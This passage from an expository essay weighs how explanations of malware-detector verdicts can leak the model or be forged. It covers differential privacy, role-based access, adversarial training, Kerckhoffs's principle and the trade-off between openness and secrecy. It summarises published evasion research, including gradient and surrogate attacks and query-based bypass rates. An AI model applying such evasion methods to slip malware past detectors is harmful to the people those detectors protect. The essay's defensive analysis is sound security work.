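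Limiting the number of queries helps only if each reply reveals little. One full attribution can be enough to copy the toy detector, so no practical limit would protect it. A per-account limit also fails if the attacker can open several accounts. A strict limit hinders honest analysts who are investigating a malware campaign, because they too submit many similar files.

Delaying explanations has a similar effect. If each explanation arrived a day late, the five submissions that reveal the order of the weights would take five days, and the vendor might retrain the detector in that time. A developer whose installer the product has blocked can often wait a day, unlike an analyst with a live alert.

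### Explanations with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal way of deciding how much noise to add. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) applies it to explainers like LIME. The paper's version fits a simple model to a set of real records, and the noise is meant to stop an outsider from learning whether any particular record is in the set.

Take two sets of records that differ by one record. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ be the explanations that the first set produces for a series of queries, and $\phi'_1, \dots, \phi'_k$ those that the second produces. The explainer is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any queries and any ranges of answers $S_1, \dots, S_k$,

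$$\Pr[\phi_1 \in S_1, \dots, \phi_k \in S_k] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\phi'_1 \in S_1, \dots, \phi'_k \in S_k] + \delta$$

If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding or removing one record can make any set of answers at most 11% more likely. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times more likely, which is a very weak guarantee.

Patel and colleagues fit a linear approximation by gradient descent and add random noise at each step. On a large collection of film reviews, with ε at 0.1 for each explanation, the five words their method ranked as most influential included an average of 3.9 of LIME's top five. That would probably be good enough for many analysts. Reducing ε to 0.01 increased the error of the explanations about sixfold on two datasets and more than twentyfold on a third.

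The error may be larger on security data. In their theory, it grows with the square root of the number of features and is inversely proportional to the number of records. The film data had 8.8 million records and 500 features. EMBER has 600,000 labelled files and about 2,400 features, so by that scaling its error at the same ε would be roughly 30 times larger.

Answering queries also uses up a limited privacy budget. By the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so 100 explanations at 0.1 each use a total of 10. Patel and colleagues slow this down by reusing earlier explanations of similar inputs, so the first hundred or so queries use most of the budget. Reuse helps less when the queries differ widely, which could be a problem with new malware that resembles nothing customers have asked about before. Once the budget is used up, the product can either stop explaining or build new, less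 accurate explanations from old ones.

All of this protects the records that the explainer uses. Strong protection for the detector's own training data generally requires private training as well, which can make the model much less accurate. Patel and colleagues measured the cost on small neural networks:

| ε used in training | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 51% |
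| 2 | 74% | 62% |
| 10 | 81% | 80% |
| No privacy | 83.6% | 84.3% |

Each review was either positive or negative, so 52% accuracy is barely better than guessing. The loss of accuracy for a current detector could be quite different, but few vendors could accept even the three-point loss at an ε of 10.

Differential privacy would not stop model extraction either. It limits the influence of any one record, and if the toy detector had learned its weights from thousands of programs, no single program would have much effect on them. An explainer could therefore be differentially private and still reveal all five weights. Patel and colleagues say that model reconstruction is not the focus of their paper.

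The technique therefore suits a vendor with sensitive records, such as one whose spam filter was trained on private emails. An easier first step is to choose the explainer carefully. The membership inference attacks in Shokri, Strobel and Zick's *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) worked on gradient-based explainers. According to Pachl and colleagues, the three researchers conjectured that explainers that alter the input, such as LIME, are not vulnerable to such attacks.

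### Restricting explanations by reader

Pachl and colleagues, who work at the German research organisation Fraunhofer and the testing company TÜV, think explanations are too useful to give up, and that too little detail defeats their purpose. They advise developers to establish first what transparency the law, technical standards and the business require, then choose an explainer that provides that and no more. Access to the explanations should depend on the reader's role. Before release, developers should try the known attacks on the explanations, and test that the explanations disclose only what is necessary and still work for the people who need them.

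The vendor of a malware detector could give its own staff full attributions, a customer's analysts three reasons in words, and the person whose file the detector blocked one reason and a right of appeal.

An attacker can buy the product and see what the analysts see, so restricting access by role protects only what the vendor also withholds from paying customers, such as full attributions and debugging logs. Withholding this output can still be valuable. A log of this kind helped researchers bypass CylancePROTECT, and an analyst could probably have done without most of it.

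An attacker who buys the product needs explanations less, because they can try thousands of changes on their own machine. Explanations matter more when each attempt is expensive or visible, as when the product runs in the vendor's cloud and the vendor keeps every submitted file. The vendor can then notice a customer who submits dozens of slightly different versions of one program, and stop explaining the results.

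A vendor should therefore assume that some attackers will read whatever its analysts read. Access rules are still worth having against attackers who don't want to pay or identify themselves.

### Training models to resist forged explanations

Limiting an explanation does little to stop an attacker from forging it. Pachl and colleagues suggest adding a digital signature, which lets the reader check that nobody has altered the explanation since the product issued it. The signature doesn't help if the attacker has made the explainer produce a false explanation, because the product will then sign it.

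Besides running several explainers, a defender can repair the explainers or improve the models. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes a debate over which of these two approaches works better. Experiments in Noppel's 2026 dissertation support improving the models, though in an unexpected way.

He started from adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to give the correct verdicts on the altered inputs. Explanation-aware adversarial training also penalises the model if the attack changes the explanation. In its simplest form, the developer minimises the average of

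$$\ell\bigl(f(\tilde x),\,y\bigr) + \lambda\, d\bigl(h(\tilde x),\,h_0(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the altered version of input $x$, $y$ is the correct verdict, $h$ is the explanation from the model in training, and $h_0$ is the explanation from the original model. The comparison with the original model is important because, if the developer only required explanations to stay the same under attack, a model that gave every input the same useless explanation would get a perfect score.

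Explanation stabilisation is a related approach that doesn't use attacks. The developer makes small random or specially constructed changes to each input and trains the model so that its gradients or outputs vary more smoothly around that input, which should keep the explanation steady.

Noppel and his co-authors compared these methods on CIFAR-10 images. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. In one test the attacker wanted GradCAM to show a square while the predicted class stayed the same, and seven people judged sample explanations to set the threshold for a successful forgery:

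| Training method | Successful forgeries | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES, MART) | 0% | 91–96 |
| Explanation-aware TRADES | 0–3% | 589 |
| Explanation-aware MART | 33–69% | 606 |
| Explanation-aware PGD-AT | 99–100% | 607 |
| RAR, an earlier explanation-aware method | 98–99% | 612 |
| Stabilisation (CRC, ATEX) | High | 120 and 757 |

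The ranges cover models trained against two versions of the attack, one that tries to produce the square as the explanation and one that tries to produce any explanation unlike the true one. Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, did at least as well as every other method and took about a sixth of the computation of the explanation-aware ones. It also left the explanations of unaltered images largely intact. Noppel concludes that explanation-aware training currently offers little or no extra benefit.

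The failures seem to come from training these models only on attacks that left the verdict unchanged. When Noppel trained explanation-aware PGD-AT on attacks that changed the verdict, at most 2% of the same forgeries succeeded. A model that resists changes to its verdict therefore seems to resist changes to its explanations too, though Noppel says the reason is unclear. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the explanation-aware methods, which used at most six training passes over the data, while the ordinary methods used ten.

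Hardening also makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. The original models classified at least 91.6% of these images correctly, while the explanation-aware versions often stayed above 80%. Ordinary adversarial training generally reduced accuracy further. A loss of ten points would be unacceptable in most malware detectors. However, accuracy on images altered to change the verdict rose from 0% to more than 40% for most methods.

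All these tests used images and GradCAM, and the training needs gradients, so it can't be applied directly to boosted trees. It also assumes an honest developer, because a supplier who wants to plant a backdoor that forges explanations has no reason to train against it. For models from outside suppliers, Noppel mentions a 2024 proposal by Kadir and colleagues, in which the customer replaces the layers that rescale signals inside the network, but he doesn't report testing it.

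### A detector with built-in explanations

XSEC, a neural network by Shreekumar and colleagues, explains its own verdicts without a separate explainer, so an attacker can't exploit an explainer's poor approximation of the model. XSEC learns a set of typical patterns for each class and, for each pattern, a mask that selects a few features. It compares the selected features of a new input with each pattern, and uses the similarities to calculate both the verdict and the importance of each feature. Because the comparison takes place inside a neural network, the explanation shows which features XSEC used but not how it combined them.

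XSEC averaged 97.3% accuracy across five security datasets. On phishing pages its accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary network. Unlike LIME, it always gives the same explanation for the same input, but this does not show how the explanation changes when an attacker alters the input.

In one test on the phishing data, Shreekumar and colleagues altered each page's features to disturb the explanation while keeping the verdict. They then measured how similar the explanations were before and after, with 1 meaning identical in direction. The similarity was 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME, and the verdict stayed the same in over 99% of cases for both. The attack did not cause all of LIME's change, since two runs of LIME on the same unaltered page shared only about 56% of their top ten features.

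The attack's goal was to change the explanation, not to produce a particular false one, so the attack doesn't show whether an attacker could make a phishing page look trivial to an analyst. Shreekumar and colleagues caution that the result doesn't establish robustness against attackers who adapt to XSEC.

XSEC's design restricts what an attacker could forge. It uses the same masks for every input, with ten patterns per class in the main tests. Explanations worked best when they combined the three closest patterns, which allows only 120 combinations for each verdict. The same restriction could help an attacker copy the detector, because an attacker who collected enough explanations would see the same masks repeatedly and could work out which features each one selects.

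## Secrecy, openness and Kerckhoffs's principle

A vendor that trims, delays or withholds its explanations is relying partly on secrecy. Cryptographers have distrusted this kind of protection for more than a century, and some researchers want detectors to meet the standard set for ciphers. That is difficult because a detector, unlike a cipher, has no key.

### What Kerckhoffs required

The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it does no harm if the enemy captures it. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, codebooks and machines, not the key. Too many people had to carry this equipment for it to stay secret, and the army could lose it in any battle. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without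 written notes and change it whenever they like.

The usual modern version of the principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It doesn't require anyone to publish a design, so an army can assume that the enemy has its cipher machines and still keep them locked up.

### Why detectors might have to meet the same standard

The argument for applying the principle to detectors starts with the fact that they are hard to keep secret. Attackers can buy the product, and they can guess a good deal about it even if they don't. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that even an attacker who supposedly knows nothing knows what the detector is for, and so roughly what data its developers used. More recent evidence comes from *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), in which researchers treated 11 commercial antivirus products as black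 boxes and learned to predict which bytes of a file determined the verdict. The decisive regions were mostly few and small, and attacks guided by these predictions evaded detection 83.8% of the time on average.

The second premise is that a test against a badly informed attacker doesn't show how well a detector would do against a well-informed one. Biggio and Roli's example is a 2013 detector for malicious PDF files. Its developers reported that their most aggressive attack had worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, and suspected that the model's complicated mathematics hid the important features. But that attack suited simpler, linear models. Biggio and other researchers then showed that an attacker could evade models like the PDF detector's by following the gradient. A year after their first report, the detector's developers used the gradient method against another detector, in a study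 described below.

The third premise, that a detector can work well enough against an attacker who knows everything about it, is much weaker than the other two. If it is false, the standard is no use to a vendor. Biggio and Roli describe several ways to design for such an attacker, including training on simulated attacks and rejecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Rejecting unusual inputs also rejects some harmless ones, and no design helps against malware whose features match benign software. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) aims for detectors with proven resistance to evasion, but notes that an earlier method, randomised smoothing, made a Windows malware detector much less accurate.

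### A detector has no key

A cipher's key is small, random and unrelated to the messages. If the enemy learns it, the correspondents choose another, and knowing the old key doesn't help the enemy find the new one.

The toy detector's closest equivalent to a key is its five weights and constant. The vendor can't pick these at random, because they have to reflect how malware differs from other software. If the vendor retrained the detector on new files, packing would still count against a program and a valid signature would still count in its favour, so most of what an attacker had learned would remain true. Every verdict also reveals a little about the weights, whereas a good cipher's output reveals practically nothing about its key.

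Most importantly, an attacker who knows the toy detector's weights can work out which changes will get malware through, whereas someone who knows how a cipher works still can't read a message without the key. Requiring a detector to withstand an attacker who knows all of it is therefore stricter than what Kerckhoffs asked of a cipher, because it leaves the detector with no secret at all.

Vendors have also tried to supply the missing secret by training several models and choosing among them at random. Suppose a vendor randomly picks one of three versions of a detector for each submission, and an altered file fools two of them. The file gets through two times in three, and an attacker who submits it three times has a 1 − (1/3)³, or 96%, chance of succeeding at least once. Giving each customer one fixed version makes resubmitting the file useless, but leaves two-thirds of customers exposed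 to it.

The versions also have to make different mistakes. Nasr and colleagues trained copies of Google's file-type classifier that differed only in their random starting point. With 10 bytes changed, malware altered to fool one copy fooled another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target itself. Keeping a copy private is therefore a real obstacle, but an attacker who trained more copies of their own and fooled them all at once came close to 90%. Google now scrambles each file's bytes with a secret, which is the closest thing here to a true key because it is small and unrelated to malware.

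Frequent retraining is equivalent to changing the key. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a weak cipher was acceptable because an army could change its key at will. Kerckhoffs agreed that an army must be able to do this, but called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during a long campaign. Old attacks may also still work after retraining. According to *Phantomware* (2026), attacks transfer more easily between detectors with similar models and training data, and successive versions of one product usually share both. Biggio and Roli classify retraining as a reactive defence, useful against attacks that have already happened.

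### What secrecy was worth to one detector

The list of features could also serve as the key. The best-known evidence on its value comes from *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), by Šrndić and Laskov, who had also developed the 2013 PDF detector. They attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files on how likely they were to be malicious. PDFrate used 202 features, of which its developers had publicly described 135. Šrndić and Laskov could alter 68 of them by adding content that PDF readers ignore, though they could only increase about half of those.

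They took 100 malicious files that PDFrate scored at almost 100% and gave the attacker four levels of knowledge. The attacker worked offline and submitted only the finished files. In one attack, they made each file's features resemble those of a benign file. In the other, they trained a surrogate and followed its gradient. The table gives the median score after the more successful attack at each level:

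| What the attacker knew | More successful attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Gradient | 33% |
| Features and algorithm | Imitation | 37% |
| Features and training data | Gradient | 29% |
| Features, algorithm and training data | Imitation | 28% |

Hiding the algorithm and the training data gained the defender only about five points. The score in the second row is higher than in the first because the researchers tried only imitation when the attacker copied the algorithm. They couldn't use the gradient attack there because PDFrate's algorithm, a random forest, has no gradient to follow. A real attacker would ignore the extra knowledge and use the gradient attack.

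Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features mattered most and that vendors must hide a critical mass of it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the fall from almost 100% to 33% compares unaltered malware with malware altered by someone who knew the features. They would have had to test an attacker who didn't know the features to measure how much hiding them helps, and they left that to future work. The attack also succeeded with a third of the features still secret. The 2026 tests on antivirus products suggest that attackers can now often work out what matters from a product's responses.

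Having the real training data also helped an attacker predict PDFrate's scores. When an attacker had the right algorithm but substitute data, their copy of PDFrate gave the attack files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate itself gave them 37%. With the real training data, the copy gave 29% and PDFrate gave 28%. Keeping the data secret did little to stop the attack, but it left the attacker much less sure whether the attack would work.

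Šrndić and Laskov also tested a defence that PDFrate's developers had suggested, which was to add simulated attacks to the training data. On their own copy of the detector, it worked well against the attacks they had simulated, but accuracy on the malicious files fell below 10% when the attack was a different one.

### Secrecy as one cost among several

Secrecy still has some value. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that a well-protected system may be harder to attack if its owner also hides how it works, since attackers first have to find out. They object to making secrecy the main protection, because the owner may then feel safe and neglect other defenses. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) similarly says that a closed design makes attacks harder but that attackers who adapt can get round it.

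*REPLICANT* (2026) gives some idea of how much hiding a model's type hinders an attacker. It describes a program that practises on a surrogate to learn which changes make malware look benign. The researchers tested it on targets that used the same features as the surrogate but a different type of model. Malware altered to fool the surrogate evaded the target 44.7% of the time. When the program instead applied what it had learned directly to the target, using the target's verdicts as it went, it succeeded with 87.4% of the malware within twenty queries. Hiding the type of model therefore added no more than about twenty queries to the attack for most files.

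When a classifier is secret, attackers also do worse if they fit their changes too closely to a surrogate. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) transferred attacks from surrogates trained on EMBER data to a random forest. FGSM, a one-step method, transferred better than methods that repeatedly refined their changes.

If the detector runs in the vendor's cloud, each query gives the vendor another chance to notice the attacker. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asks whether a system can gain security by studying its attackers and adapting to them, just as they study and adapt to it. A vendor that withholds the reasons for its detector's verdicts makes attackers probe more, and it can learn from the probing if it keeps and examines the submissions. Otherwise, withholding the reasons only delays the attackers.

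### The case for openness

Elastic, a company that sells security software, publishes every rule and signature that its endpoint product uses to block threats on computers and other networked devices. Elastic's *Continued leadership in open and transparent security* argues that customers can see where the product is strong and spend their own effort on the gaps, and that attackers will get the rules anyway, by copying them from a machine's disk or memory or by trial and error. Elastic therefore tries to write rules about techniques that attackers can hardly avoid, and to have further layers of protection behind each rule. The company also expects competitors to copy its work, and accepts this.

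This is close to Kerckhoffs's standard. In the toy detector, the write to the startup folder would make a good public rule because some malware depends on it, while version information would make a poor one. Elastic's reasons are plausible, but it is an interested party and gives no figures on whether attackers evaded its product more or less often after publication.

Openness can also help customers correct mistakes. If a company's own unsigned installer keeps setting off an alert, an administrator who can read the rule can write an exception for just that installer. An administrator who sees only the verdict "malicious" may have to exempt a whole folder, which malware could then use. In a 2025 announcement, Elastic says vendors who won't reveal how they build their protections leave security teams unsure how to adapt those protections.

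Outside testing is the other main benefit of publication. In January 2025, Elastic began offering rewards for ways to bypass its Windows behaviour rules. Researchers had to run their own program on a protected machine, starting from a file that a user had downloaded and opened. Getting past one rule did not count as a full bypass if another raised an alert. The offer excluded techniques that relied on exceptions, which make a rule ignore certain harmless activity. Elastic publishes many of those exceptions, and they are an obvious place for an attacker to look, so the offer did not test one of the main risks of publication.

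Elastic's example also covers rules rather than a learned model. An engineer can read a rule, see why it failed and rewrite it. The causes of a learned detector's mistakes are spread over many parameters, and correcting one mistake can cause others.

### The case for withholding details

Many vendors are less open. SentinelOne's *Report A Security Issue* describes a private programme whose participants may not discuss even resolved vulnerabilities without written consent. Missed detections appear to be out of scope. Excluding them makes some sense if a vendor regards them as routine, since every detector misses some malware and the reports could be endless.

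Vendors can also argue that delay itself is valuable, because a bypass that takes a month to find does less harm than one that takes a day, especially if the vendor retrains in the meantime. Kerckhoffs faced a similar argument that wartime orders needed to stay secret for only three or four hours. He replied that an enemy who had worked out one message could instantly read every other message in the same key. Similarly, a bypass can work against every customer with the same detector, so the delay protects them only until the first attacker succeeds.

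Vendors also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A vendor may have spent years building its detection knowledge, and *Breaking the Black Box* lists unauthorised copying among the dangers of leaking it. *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (2026) proposes to protect the signatures in closed antivirus products by matching files through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a file's content. The researchers provide code for a reference version, so they evidently don't expect the method itself to stay secret, which is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than hiding everything.

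### Two detectors after a year

Suppose two malware detectors have the same detection rate and the same low false alarm rate in ordinary tests, but one vendor publishes the reasons for every verdict and the other publishes only the verdicts. The open detector would be safer after a year only if something offset whatever attackers had learned from the published reasons.

Suppose attackers find ten bypasses for the closed detector during the year, and each works for 60 days before the vendor blocks it, for a total of 600 days of exposure. If the published reasons help attackers find twenty bypasses, the open detector is safer only if each lasts less than 30 days on average. Attackers with a good surrogate model have little need of the published reasons, so publishing them might add far fewer than ten bypasses.

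Honest testers would also have to find many of the bypasses first. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to work out when this happens. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine, and closed systems cost more to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers generally gain more from finding a flaw, so they are more willing to pay the extra cost. The chance that hacker *i* finds the first flaw depends on skill:

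$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)}$$

Here $w(s_i)$ is a weight that rises with the hacker's skill, and the sum covers everyone examining the same system. If four honest hackers and one malicious one, all equally skilled, examine an open system, the malicious one has a 20% chance of finding a flaw first. If only one of each examines a closed system, that chance is 50%. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, someone malicious is more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one.

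The proof assumes that examining an open system costs nothing for at least some honest hackers. In the model, "open" also covers rewards for reports and promises not to sue researchers. A vendor could offer both without publishing the reasons for its verdicts, and might get much of the benefit of openness.

Park and Park leave out what happens after someone finds a flaw, which may be the hardest part for a detector. Patching an ordinary software flaw usually removes it, but a learned detector may have practically endless bypasses, and judging by PDFrate, training on one attack can leave the detector open to the next. The open vendor would have to use each report to quickly block a whole class of attacks. Park and Park note that AI tools already find software flaws faster than people can fix them. They think this could strengthen their result, for instance by making honest reporting less rewarding,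 but it would also make it harder for the open vendor to keep up with repairs.

Customers would also have to use the reasons, for example to replace broad exceptions with narrow ones. If customers ignored the reasons, publishing them would help only testers and attackers.

To test whether showing reasons to customers affects infections, a vendor would need two separately trained detectors with different weaknesses, and enough attackers interested in each. If the vendor used one detector and showed reasons to only half its customers, a bypass that an attacker learned from those reasons would work equally well against the other half, so comparing infections between the halves wouldn't settle the question.
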